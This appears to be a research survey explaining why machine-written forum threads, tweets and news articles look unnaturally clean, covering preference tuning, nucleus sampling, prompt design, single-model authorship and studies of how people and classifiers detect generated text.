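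To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 (±0.07 for both).

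Preference optimisation then rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(*r*/β). Substituting the formula for *r* gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

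The tuned model therefore raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to open a forum post, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the power, γ, is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The rarest opening falls from one post in ten to about one in 250, although raters considered it no worse than the others. A misspelled opening would lose even more, since it is improbable to begin with and raters are also likely to mark it down for the misspelling.

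The HelpSteer result is evidence of the bias, but it doesn't establish the whole theory. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so α may partly reflect a reasonable preference for clearer prose. The step from biased ratings to a narrower model is a mathematical derivation that assumes training reaches its optimum. The theory also concerns variety among acceptable answers, such as different jokes about coffee, and doesn't specifically address typos or digressions. It may well explain why posts sound alike, but it is a more speculative explanation for why they are clean.

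Some developers use language models instead of people as raters. Abbas's experiments hint at a possible problem with this. He gave GPT-4o the first part of a podcast transcript and two continuations, and asked which one was human. When GPT-4o had written the false continuation itself, it picked the real one only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. A simple program that measured how similar each continuation was to the opening was right on all 100 transcripts. Identifying a human author is a different task from rating quality, but a model that mistakes tidy speech for real speech is a poor judge of writing in a spoken genre.

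### How decoding removes typos

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, called the decoding method, picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Full sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 1% comes up about once in a hundred draws.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise called nucleus sampling, or top-*p* sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For each new token, the program sorts the possible tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches a threshold *p*, such as 0.95. It discards all the other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a token from what is left to add to the text.

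Take a forum post that begins "does anyone". With invented figures, and treating the misspelling as a single token for simplicity, the next step might look like this:

| Next token | Probability from the model | Probability after a cut at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| know | 62% | 64.6% |
| have | 20% | 20.8% |
| else | 9% | 9.4% |
| remember | 5% | 5.2% |
| other correctly spelled words, each under 1% | 3% | 0 |
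| knwo | 1% | 0 |

The first three words add up to 91%, so the program also keeps *remember*, which brings the total to 96%. It discards the remaining words, which hold only 4% of the probability but include all the misspellings. If every step of a 100-token post had a 1% chance of a misspelling, full sampling would produce one misspelling per post on average, and about 63% of posts would contain at least one. With the same cut at every step, no post would contain any.

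Top-*p* sampling keeps a token if the tokens more probable than it add up to less than *p*, so a common misspelling can survive at a step where hundreds of words are plausible and none is dominant. The cutoff is most likely to exclude misspellings at predictable steps, where one correct spelling has most of the probability and its misspellings share the rest. Typos earlier in a post should also make later ones more probable.

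Holtzman and colleagues had good reasons for discarding the tail of improbable tokens. The full-sampling example in their paper continues a news story about stranded whales with a migration of "umidauda", a word the model invented. They also measured perplexity for OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, compared with 22.73 for full sampling, 1.50 for greedy decoding and 13.13 for nucleus sampling at 0.95. On average, nucleus sampling produces text about as predictable as a person's, but it excludes the very improbable tokens that a person occasionally types.

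One of the human passages in the same paper shows what goes missing. It comes from a review of computer power supplies and contains a stray half-sentence, "not" where "note" was evidently meant, and a capitalised "With" in the middle of a sentence. A probability threshold can't tell these slips from an "umidauda". Finlayson and Koller (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that such thresholds can exclude every token that would never occur in real text, but only by also excluding some that would.

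It is less clear whether decoding matters much for today's over-clean text. Rallapalli and colleagues compared greedy decoding with full sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty, and found that the choice of model generally affected style more than the decoding method did. The exceptions were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-2. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* reports no systematic effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme before sampling. Both comparisons show that decoding has little effect on grammar, but neither included nucleus sampling, and neither tested the typo example, because Biber's features don't count misspellings.

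Turning off the cut may also do little to restore typos once a model has been tuned. If preference optimisation cubed the probabilities in the table, "knwo" would fall from 1% to about 0.0004%, or one misspelling in roughly 2,500 posts of 100 tokens. The formula applies to whole answers, so this is only a rough guide. The possible loss of typos in tuning is one argument for drafting with a base model.

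### Prompts that supply only a topic and a genre

Someone who asks for "a forum thread about the closure of Harrow Lane bridge" has specified a topic and a genre, and a model that follows instructions will make every sentence fit both. Real documents also contain material that their writers included for other reasons. A woman who asks about the number 14 bus may mention her mother's hospital appointment because that is why she needs the bus. A reporter may add a councillor's complaint about last year's budget because the councillor insisted on it. A paper may include a paragraph only because a reviewer asked for it. The prompt contains none of these details, and an assistant that added them unasked would usually give a worse answer.

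Synthetic document finetuning makes the problem worse. Its prompts specify a fact as well as a topic, and the document exists to convey that fact. Sutradhar and Roger's recipe loosens this a little with a setting in which the document mentions the fact only in passing. But then the model needs something else to write about, which the prompt may not supply.

There is evidence that prompts affect style in general. In one test from the Czech and British benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo continued the same texts with two system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One was a short request to continue in the same style. The other was the long prompt that made the model behave as ChatGPT, followed by an instruction to continue the text. In English, the long prompt shifted the style of every genre by a similar and fairly large amount, and made the output more like GPT-4's than like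 GPT-3.5 Turbo's with the short prompt.

But better prompts don't remove all the habits. Reinhart and Markey gave their models 500 words of human text, and the models in Rallapalli and colleagues' data had only a title, yet both sets of models overused many of the same features. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to make only minimal edits to people's essays still increased adjective use by 40% to 87% and cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%. People who revised their own essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models had the whole essay to work from, so a lack of information can't explain the changes they made.

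These experiments deal with grammar, and thin prompts are a more natural explanation for missing digressions. To test that, a researcher could keep the model and genre fixed and vary how much irrelevant background the prompt gives about the writer's day, grudges and deadlines. The prompt would be the cause if the extra background led to digressions like those in real posts, but the model would be the cause if it worked every detail neatly into the main topic.

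### One writer for every voice

A real forum thread has many authors, who differ in education, patience and the keyboards they use. In a synthetic thread, one model writes every post. A single model may likewise write all the news reports, papers and angry letters to the editor in a synthetic corpus.

Models seem to keep their own style when they imitate people. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated the writing of individual reviewers. When the researchers plotted the reviews by similarity, each model's output formed its own cluster, although some models had a wider range than others. Reinhart and Markey trained a classifier to identify whether a text was written by a person or by one of six models, and if so, which one. It was right 66% of the time (guessing would give 14%), and most of its mistakes confused a larger and a smaller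 version of the same model.

These habits make a large corpus repetitive. *Tapestry* appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, across all six kinds of text. At that rate, about 9,200 of 40,000 synthetic documents would contain the word. Less conspicuous phrases recur too. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in a large machine-written corpus, compared with 870 in its human counterpart. The same names also recur across invented documents.

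Models also make people's writing more alike when they edit it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), several models polished or rephrased human texts, which kept their meaning but became more uniform in style. This is good evidence that a model can erase differences between authors, because the differences were there before the editing.

Matching the average typo rate of real posts does not reproduce how typos are distributed among writers. Suppose 40% of forum members make a typo in every post and the other 60% never do. A developer could match the overall rate by inserting a typo into 40% of synthetic posts, chosen at random. But among members with ten posts each, 60% of the real ones would have no typos, compared with only 0.6% of the synthetic ones (0.6 to the power of 10). Nearly all the synthetic members would make typos in some posts but not in others.

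A model that writes a whole thread in one pass has the full text of the earlier posts available for every reply and no separate person behind each name, so nothing makes one member skim, misread or answer the wrong question. This is a plausible explanation for overly clean threads, but the experiments on imitated reviewers and rephrased texts don't test it, because they involve one document at a time. A single author also doesn't always produce too little variety, since the machine conversations that Nieth and colleagues measured had too much.

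## Forum threads and social media posts

A forum thread has many authors, so it has conventions at three levels. Single posts vary widely in length and contain typos, slang, links, mentions of other users and references that outsiders would not understand. Between posts, people change the subject, misunderstand one another, argue, answer in a word or two and leave questions unanswered. Over the years, a community also develops in-jokes, a history of moderators' interventions and well-known members. Researchers have good figures on how well models imitate single posts and partial figures for replies, but there appear to be no published measurements of how well models imitate a community.

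### The same thread twice

Two invented threads about Harrow Lane bridge show the difference. Each indented post answers the post it sits under. The first thread is over-clean:

- "Hi everyone! Harrow Lane bridge is closed again. Does anyone know whether the number 14 bus still crosses it?"
  - "Great question! The 14 is running via Mill Road instead, so I would allow an extra ten minutes."
  - "I agree, the diversion via Mill Road adds about ten minutes. It is frustrating, but safety comes first."
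  - "Exactly, safety has to come first. The operator's app also has live updates, which I find really useful for planning."
  - "Thank you all, this is so helpful! I will allow ten extra minutes and check the app."

The second is closer to what people write:

- "they shut harrow lane AGAIN?? does anyone know if the 14 still goes over"
  - "mill rd"
    - "does it still stop at the hospital that way? mums got an appt thurs"
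  - "It's been open since June, I drove over it on Sunday."
    - "thats harrow ROAD"
  - "Fourth closure since 2022. They had the money to repaint the railings and nobody thought to look underneath. I was on the 2019 job and we told them about the drainage then. It's in the report. My brother in law still has a copy becuase they never asked for it back"
    - "took you nearly an hour to get to the railings dave, are you ill"
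      - [comment removed by a moderator]

The realistic posts contain a misspelling ("becuase"), missing apostrophes and capitals, and abbreviations such as "appt". They also leave out context. Nobody explains that the 14 is a bus, and "mill rd" makes sense as an answer only to someone who knows the area. The comments range from 2 to 51 words, compared with 17 to 20 in the over-clean thread.

The replies also differ. One member confuses Harrow Lane with Harrow Road, another corrects the mistake in three words, and nobody answers the question about the hospital. The long complaint about drainage doesn't help anyone waiting for a bus. In the over-clean thread, everyone stays on the subject and accepts the first answer, and the person who asked comes back to say thanks.

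The joke about the railings makes sense only if Dave has complained about them many times, so it implies a history that the over-clean thread lacks. The removed comment implies that there is a moderator and that somebody probably broke a rule.

The second thread packs nearly every convention into eight posts, which few real threads do, so it isn't a good template. A thousand threads that each had one misreading and one removed comment would be as uniform as a thousand polite ones.

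### Single posts

The most detailed figures for single posts come from X, formerly Twitter. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) started with 11,000 real tweets on eleven contested topics, such as Brexit and abortion. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and four chat models then wrote a casual tweet from each summary. They also fine-tuned the same models on up to 2,000 unrelated real tweets and repeated the task. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

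The table gives their results for GPT-4o. Each score is the probability that a randomly drawn machine tweet has more of the feature than a randomly drawn human tweet, minus the probability that it has less. Zero means no difference, and +1 means that every machine tweet has more than every human one.

| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | +0.92 | +0.05 |
| Length in characters | +0.60 | +0.08 |
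| Contractions | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Offensive words | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Capitals relative to lower-case letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | +0.11 |

Ordinary GPT-4o's tweets were informal enough. They overused the obvious signs of casual writing, such as emojis, hashtags and contractions, but seldom mentioned another user or linked to anything. The fine-tuned model came close to the human rate of mentions and links, although it worked from the same summaries, which gave it nobody to mention and no page to link to. It presumably invented the names and addresses, so the prompt alone does not explain ordinary GPT-4o's omissions.

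Fine-tuning also removed most of the other differences. It overcorrected hashtags, which the model then used less than people did, and it did not change the shortage of capital letters.

The result for typos is harder to interpret. The team counted typos and non-standard spellings with a spelling checker, but misspellings are missing from its table for GPT-4o, which omits features with negligible differences. This suggests that the model's tweets had about as many misspellings as the human ones, which is surprising because a tuned model should make few typing errors. But a spelling checker also flags names and slang, so the count may be a poor measure of actual typos.

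In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) studied replies instead of standalone tweets. They showed Qwen3 8B three earlier tweets with a real user's reply to each, then asked it to write that user's reply to a fourth. The data were political discussions in English and German from the first half of 2023. They also fine-tuned a version of the model for each language on 5,000 such examples.

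The team compared 1,000 real replies per language with the replies from each version of the model. The comparison covered four groups of features:

- style and complexity, including readability
- parts of speech and named entities
- topic, emotion and sentiment
- how the replies cluster by meaning

They averaged the features over each collection and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, which is 1 when the two profiles have the same proportions. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to people on all four groups in both languages. Similarity in how the replies cluster improved most, rising from 0.80 to 0.97 in German and from 0.90 to 0.96 in English. Because these scores compare averages, they can be high even if the model's replies vary much less than real ones. The team removed every exchange that contained a web address, so the data can't show whether the model links as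 often as people do.

Without fine-tuning, Qwen's replies used conjunctions differently, which the team interprets as a sign of more complex sentences. They also had a more positive tone than the human replies. Machine posts are not always too cheerful, though researchers often report that they are. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote Reddit comments with more anger and less joy than the comments it was imitating. A developer who corrects for cheerfulness without measuring it first could therefore make the imitation worse. Gemini did better on formality, with an accuracy of about 74%.

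### Replies

A thread can be artificial even if each comment could pass for real. In *ThreadBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,817 real Reddit threads about subjects such as cameras, health and television, and compared them with threads from two existing simulators. OASIS simulates a social network whose users are language-model agents, and SynthPAI generates Reddit discussions among people with invented profiles. In the table, both simulators use GPT-5.4 mini.

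| | Real threads | OASIS | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median comment length in words | 19 | 56 | 7 |
| Variation in length (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Short fragments without closing punctuation | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| Comments with a link | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments that open by agreeing | 6% | 35% | 30% |
| Comments that answer another comment | 46% | 0% | 85% |

The two simulators use the same model but err in opposite directions on length and structure, so those errors depend heavily on how each program organises the conversation. In OASIS, no comment replied to another comment with any of the three models the team tried, so the flat structure comes from the simulator. Both systems produce too much agreement, which is more likely to come from the model. Neither system produced links, but that would be hard to notice in one short thread, since about 82% of real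 sets of seven comments would have none either (0.972 to the power of 7, if links are independent).

In one of the real threads, someone asked whether a monitor is better than a television for gaming. People replied with technical answers, a short question, a joke about the jargon and a story about having only $200 to spend. The OASIS version had 14 comments, most about 70 words long. All 14 mentioned a desk, three opened with the same sentence, and in five the commenter claimed to be late to the debate. In SynthPAI's version, 31 of the 80 comments opened with "yep" or "yeah", and seven included the verdict "monitor wins".

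Yu and colleagues also built ThreadPDG, a system that produces threads much closer to real ones. One model plans each branch of the discussion from a real thread, and another writes the comments. The system copies the real thread's reply structure and approximate comment lengths, writes up to three drafts, and combines the branches that best match target scores from real threads.

A system passes on a score if two statistical tests find no significant difference between 150 generated threads and 150 real ones. With GPT-5.4 mini, ThreadPDG passed on 67% to 92% of the twelve scores, depending on the subject, compared with 0% to 17% for the two simulators. But ThreadPDG chooses branches using the same kinds of score that the benchmark tests. With only one draft, it passed on 33% to 58%. Extra drafts may not improve habits that the twelve scores don't measure. In the thread about monitors, for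 instance, one comment answered a question with "Thanks, that clears it up!"

A human reader would be unlikely to make the mistake in that comment. The closest measurements of human misunderstandings come from meetings and debates, not forums. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, gave models parts of 300 real conversations and asked for the next 30 turns. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for ten kinds of behaviour, including misunderstandings, interruptions, evasive answers and off-topic remarks.

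All ten occurred in the human conversations but were nearly absent when GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once from an ordinary prompt. On a ten-point scale for cooperation between participants, o4-mini gave the human conversations an average of 5.7 and those by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 averages between 8.6 and 9.9.

Asking for disorder didn't solve the problem. The team listed the ten behaviours in the prompt and asked the models to match how often these behaviours occurred earlier in the conversation. When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, it produced far too many of them, and its cooperation score fell to 1.3. In one conversation written by GPT-5.1, participants repeatedly misunderstood a professor on the same technical point.

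After fine-tuning on real conversations, GPT-4.1 got the same cooperation score as people, but it did so by repeating itself too much. In one of its meetings, the participants did little but say "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". This fault showed up in counts of each behaviour but not in the average score.

In the same experiment, the list of behaviours had almost no effect when GPT-4.1 wrote 30 turns in a single call. Writing one turn at a time made the conversations less tidy, but much of the disorder was repetition. Separate calls therefore seem to help with overly tidy threads without giving each member a separate point of view.

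The counts are rough. In a check on 1,080 turns, o4-mini flagged 42 with unclear intentions, while five human annotators flagged about 10 on average. It flagged 12 interruptions, compared with the annotators' 33. The annotators also disagreed with one another about which conversations had more misunderstandings. The near absence of these behaviours in the model conversations is more convincing than the exact rates, because o4-mini found plenty of them in the human conversations. Models may well behave similarly in forum threads, but forum members can't interrupt one another and can leave without excusing themselves.

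### Communities

In-jokes, moderation and familiar members all depend on what happened in earlier threads, but the experiments above treat each thread or post separately. Some teams also remove traces of the community when they prepare the data. Yu and colleagues strip out usernames before scoring their threads, and Münker and colleagues drop the users who reply most often to prevent the model from memorising individuals. These are sensible precautions for privacy or training, but they also remove the community's regular members from the data.

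Münker and colleagues supply three earlier replies, the closest these experiments come to a user's history. But the team compares whole collections and doesn't test whether a reply sounds like the particular user it is meant to imitate.

A researcher could easily count some community conventions by taking all of one forum's threads from a month and recording how many members return, how often comments disappear, and how often posts mention earlier threads. In-jokes are harder to count because that requires someone who knows the forum. A synthetic corpus would also need members who recur across threads. If a model writes each thread independently, it can invent a joke about Dave's railings, but there are no earlier complaints for the joke to refer to.

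### The Collective Turing Test

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) examined whether ordinary readers can recognise a machine-written thread. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before running the experiment.

The team selected 16 Reddit posts on eight topics, such as food, health and sport, and the first 20 comments on each. They kept the reply structure and replaced every comment with a machine-written one of about the same length. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B wrote the comments one at a time, each in a new session that contained the post and the comments generated so far. The team instructed the model to behave like a Reddit user who wants to express opinions, include some typos and an occasional emoji, omit the final full stop more often than not, and never explicitly agree with other users.

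Participants saw the real and generated conversations side by side, with identical usernames and profile pictures, and chose the one they thought was human. They saw the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the team had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants.

The participants mistook the machine conversation for the human one 39% of the time. They told the two apart correctly 66% of the time when the machine was GPT-4o and 56% when it was Llama, a statistically significant difference. This fitted the first hypothesis, that Llama would be harder to detect. A typing error in the preregistration reversed this hypothesis, but the accompanying explanation stated it correctly. A technical fault also left out the two conversations about films that the plan had included.

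The team suggests that Llama did better because its training data probably include social media and because its answers are less polished. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also covers only two models from 2024, so it doesn't show which newer models would do best.

The second hypothesis was that longer conversations would be easier to judge, but length had no significant effect overall. When the team treated each length separately, only conversations of eight comments were significantly easier than those with a single comment. By their estimates for GPT-4o, people would be right about 60% of the time with one comment, 75% with eight and 66% with sixteen. The drop at sixteen may be due to fatigue, since a longer thread gives an attentive reader more evidence.

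Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% is above the 30% traditionally associated with passing Turing's test. But Turing imagined a judge who could ask questions, whereas these participants could only read. In a choice between two conversations, a perfect imitation would fool people 50% of the time. The experiment also gave the models the correct structure and lengths, which OASIS and SynthPAI got wrong. It shows that people often mistake the models' wording for a person's, but it doesn't test whether a model can produce a realistic thread unaided.

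The team also asked participants how they had recognised the machine conversations, and analysed the answers of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time. Most of them mentioned style. About 19% mentioned conformity, including too much agreement, although the prompt had told the models not to agree openly. Another 14% mentioned length, although the lengths were nearly the same.

These 58 people may not have been better judges than the rest. Participants judged about six pairs each, so reaching 80% meant getting at least five right. If everyone had the same 61% chance on each pair, about 51 of the 203 would do that well by luck. The 58 people's answers show what readers think they notice, but they are weak evidence of which clues work.

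### Why classifiers notice what readers miss

Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 people to label tweets as human- or machine-written, and tested classifiers on the same kind of tweet. Their main classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on labelled human and machine tweets. They also tested GPTZero, a commercial detector, without further training.

| Correct answers | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
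|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets from the model under test | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets | as above | 50.5% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |

Much of the classifier's advantage over the human participants came from training on tweets by the same model it was tested on. When RoBERTa's machine-written training examples all came from ordinary GPT-4o, it did no better than guessing on the fine-tuned model's tweets. Training it on examples from another version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on fewer tweets, raised its accuracy to 69%. The human participants had no comparable training, and a detector in practice would rarely have it either, because someone running a fake campaign has no reason to publish their model.

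Münker and colleagues found a similar pattern with classifiers that sorted replies into three classes: human, prompted Qwen and fine-tuned Qwen. They report an F1 score for each class. F1 combines the share of the class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and a perfect classifier scores 1. With the best overall combination of features, the results were:

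| F1 score | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted replies | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned replies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Human replies | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Word frequencies alone gave nearly the same scores for the prompted replies, 0.78 in English and 0.83 in German. Pagan and colleagues also found persistent differences in emotion and style with their computational Turing test, which uses classifiers as judges.

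Classifiers can also exploit habits that are unremarkable in any one comment. In Yu and colleagues' data, 35% of OASIS comments open by agreeing, compared with 6% of real ones. A detector that checks only for this would be right about 65% of the time on a single comment. Given ten independent comments, it would be right about 90% of the time if it labeled them machine-written whenever two or more open by agreeing. A reader could apply the same rule, but would have to know the usual rate and keep count.

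Practice may help people too, as it did for Russell and colleagues' experienced judges of news articles. Bouleimen and colleagues asked their participants how often they used Reddit and chat assistants, but don't report whether the frequent users did better.

Less practised readers can miss even large faults. Yu and colleagues asked 436 people to compare 240 pairs of real and generated discussions, with "cannot distinguish" as a possible answer. By majority vote, they failed to identify the real discussion in 61% of the pairs with OASIS and 79% of those with ThreadPDG. These figures aren't comparable with the 39% in the Collective Turing Test, because participants in that study had to choose. A team that relied on such readers could approve a corpus of threads in which no commenter replies to another and a third of the comments begin by agreeing.

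## News articles

An editor has usually corrected a news report, so the absence of typos doesn't look odd, as it would in a forum thread. This makes news one of the easier genres for a language model to imitate in style. The conventions for evidence are harder to imitate, because a news report shows who told the reporter what, where and when, and a model writing from a prompt hasn't interviewed anyone or visited the scene.

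### What the conventions are for

The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) and Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* (2008 edition) cover most of these conventions.

News reports often open with a dateline, such as "LEEDS, 4 March", to show where the agency got its basic information. Reuters uses a dateline only if its staff or freelancers are gathering news on the spot. The Associated Press adds a byline (the writer's name) to a datelined story only if the writer was there, so a reporter's name above "LEEDS" implies that they went there.

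The first sentence, called the lead, presents the newest and most important fact, and the other facts follow in declining order of importance. Journalists call this structure an inverted pyramid. It lets a sub-editor cut from the bottom and still leave a complete story. A news report therefore rarely needs a conclusion, since sub-editors cut the last paragraph first. Reuters reporters apply the same order to figures, writing that profits rose "to x from y", with the new number first.

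Background belongs near the top, often in a short second or third paragraph about why the news matters. Associated Press staff may reuse short background passages from colleagues' earlier stories, so some repetition across a news archive is normal.

Attribution links a claim to its source. The Associated Press requires it for anything someone could reasonably dispute. It must include the source's full name and enough detail, such as a job title or employer, to show why the person is credible. The agency's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the attribution should be in the same sentence as the claim. Facts that the agency's own journalists witnessed or confirmed don't need attribution.

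The rules for unnamed sources are stricter. An Associated Press reporter may use one only for information (not opinion) that is vital to the story and unavailable in any other way, and only if the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager must approve the material, and the story must explain why the source wanted anonymity. "A source" is too vague, but "a senior official in the British Foreign Office" is acceptable. The Associated Press also bans attributing common views to unnamed "analysts" or "diplomats" when a reporter could easily get those views from a named person. A Reuters reporter who has only one source must not write "sources".

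The Associated Press doesn't alter quotations, even to correct grammar, while the Reuters handbook permits small grammatical corrections but no rewording. Both agencies want readers to know the setting of a quotation, such as a press conference or a phone call.

When a story portrays someone negatively, the reporter must try to reach that person. If the attempt fails, the Associated Press requires the reporter to describe it in the story, which is why reports contain lines like "did not respond to two emails". When the agency gets a fact wrong, it must publish a notice labelled as a correction, not as a "clarification" or "minor edits".

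Human reporters sometimes break these rules, and some kinds of article have different ones. A magazine feature, for instance, may open with a scene and end with a flourish.

### What generated reports leave out

The most detailed evidence of what readers notice comes from the five experienced judges in the experiments by Russell and colleagues. They wrote a paragraph to explain each of their 1,500 decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations by the clues they mentioned. The most common clues were vocabulary (53% of explanations) and sentence structure (36%). Others relate more closely to news conventions:

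| Clue | Share of explanations | What the judges associated with machine articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 22% | Formal, alike from one speaker to the next, and close in style to the text around them |
| Conclusions | 13% | Tidy, optimistic summaries |
| Names and titles | 12% | The same few names, and "Dr." for every expert |
| Introductions | 7% | Generic statements or scenery, with little background |
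| Factual accuracy | 7% | Errors and invented details |

These shares include explanations given for human articles and for wrong decisions. Only 50 of the 150 human articles came from a news agency or a newspaper. The rest came from magazines such as *Smithsonian* and *National Geographic*, where a tidy ending is a weaker clue to machine writing than it would be in an agency report.

The wording of the quotations is evidence of the model's habits, but their presence isn't, because the prompt also asked for quotations from relevant experts. A reporter normally quotes someone for an opinion, an admission or a turn of phrase that the reporter couldn't supply. The judges complained that machine-written quotations repeated the article's points in the article's style. They also noticed that quotations always had the same format in articles GPT-4o had paraphrased sentence by sentence, such as being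 placed at the end of each paragraph. One judge thought the quotations in a human-written article were real because they were short and fragmentary, and the writer had evidently needed to find a way to fit them in.

Only one machine article fooled a majority of the panel, a feature by o1-pro about the search for an undiscovered ninth planet. Its vocabulary gave the judges little to go on, but its sourcing has several of the faults that an agency editor would look for:

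- The three experts it quotes are real astronomers, but nothing shows whether they spoke by phone, by email or at a conference. A model wrote their quotations, so they presumably never said the words.
- Everyone who doubts the planet's existence belongs to an unnamed group, either "skeptics" or "others".
- A new observatory will start full operations "in the near future", with no date.
- The text describes the observatory as a leap forward, and an astronomer then describes it as a "game-changer".
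- One section gives a paragraph each to finding the planet and not finding it, and the last sentence praises "the human desire to uncover the unseen".

These observations concern a single article. OpenAI's machine-written news feature has some of the same faults, since it cites unnamed "researchers" and gives no place or date. There appears to be no published count of how often generated news attributes claims to vague groups or omits how the reporter knows something.

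Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) audited the American press in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which provides evidence about missing times and places. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 5.2% of these as machine-written and 3.9% as mixed. They also gathered about 20,000 articles by ten reporters who had several recent articles with one of these labels, and compared excerpts from before and after the reporters apparently began using AI.

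In 2019, one of these reporters wrote about a plan to restore California's Salton Sea and gave the name of the water manager who had described it and the date of the meeting, 30 April. In a later article that Pangram flagged, the same reporter wrote that a new state agency was "poised to lead the charge". Another reporter's human-written article gives the time of a United Nations session as a Tuesday afternoon, while a flagged one cites "a recent statement" by the government of Guyana. The flagged article gives the exact date of an American ceasefire plan but not of the statement, even though the statement is the new event and its date is the one a lead most needs.

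The audit team chose these excerpts as illustrations, and the excerpts cover different subjects, so they don't show how common the change is. Pangram also flagged the articles based on their style, so some stylistic difference is inevitable.

Vocabulary may also differ less between outlets when articles are machine-written. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) compares paragraphs from opinion articles using the Brunet index, a measure of vocabulary richness. Human-written paragraphs averaged 55.1 in local outlets and 66.8 in major ones. Paragraphs that detectors flagged as machine-written averaged 75.1 and 77.1, so the gap shrank from about 12 points to 2. The paper interprets higher scores as richer vocabulary, but under the index's usual definition they indicate poorer vocabulary. The gap narrows under either interpretation, which is consistent with machines writing in a similar style for every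 outlet. However, the comparison covers only opinion articles and relies on detectors to identify machine-written text.

### Who notices

Most people can't tell machine-written news from human-written news. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants on news text written by people and by six models. Participants rated on separate scales whether a person or a machine wrote each text and whether it was legitimate or fake. Separate scales are useful because both people and machines can write true or false stories.

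Participants' ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly for any of the six models, including small ones with 7 billion parameters. People who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate (correlation 0.35), but political orientation made no significant difference. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, but participants judged only about two texts each on average, so relatively few can have read that many.

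This agrees with the earlier experiments by Russell and colleagues, in which four inexperienced judges performed near chance. The experienced panel did much better and matched the best automatic detector. The table shows the share of machine-written articles that each detected in five batches of 30. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are free tools that estimate how predictable a text is.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
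|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 97% | 57% | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

None of the detectors wrongly flagged more than about 2% of the human articles overall. They all caught every article by plain GPT-4o, so a test on that model alone would have hidden the differences between them.

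The prompt for o1-pro's humanised articles included many of the fixes a developer might try. It contained real articles from the same publication and instructions to name specific places, people and figures, avoid opening with a scene, and leave out the neat conclusion. The resulting articles evaded the free detectors almost completely, but not the panel. One remaining clue was that the model used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than human writers did.

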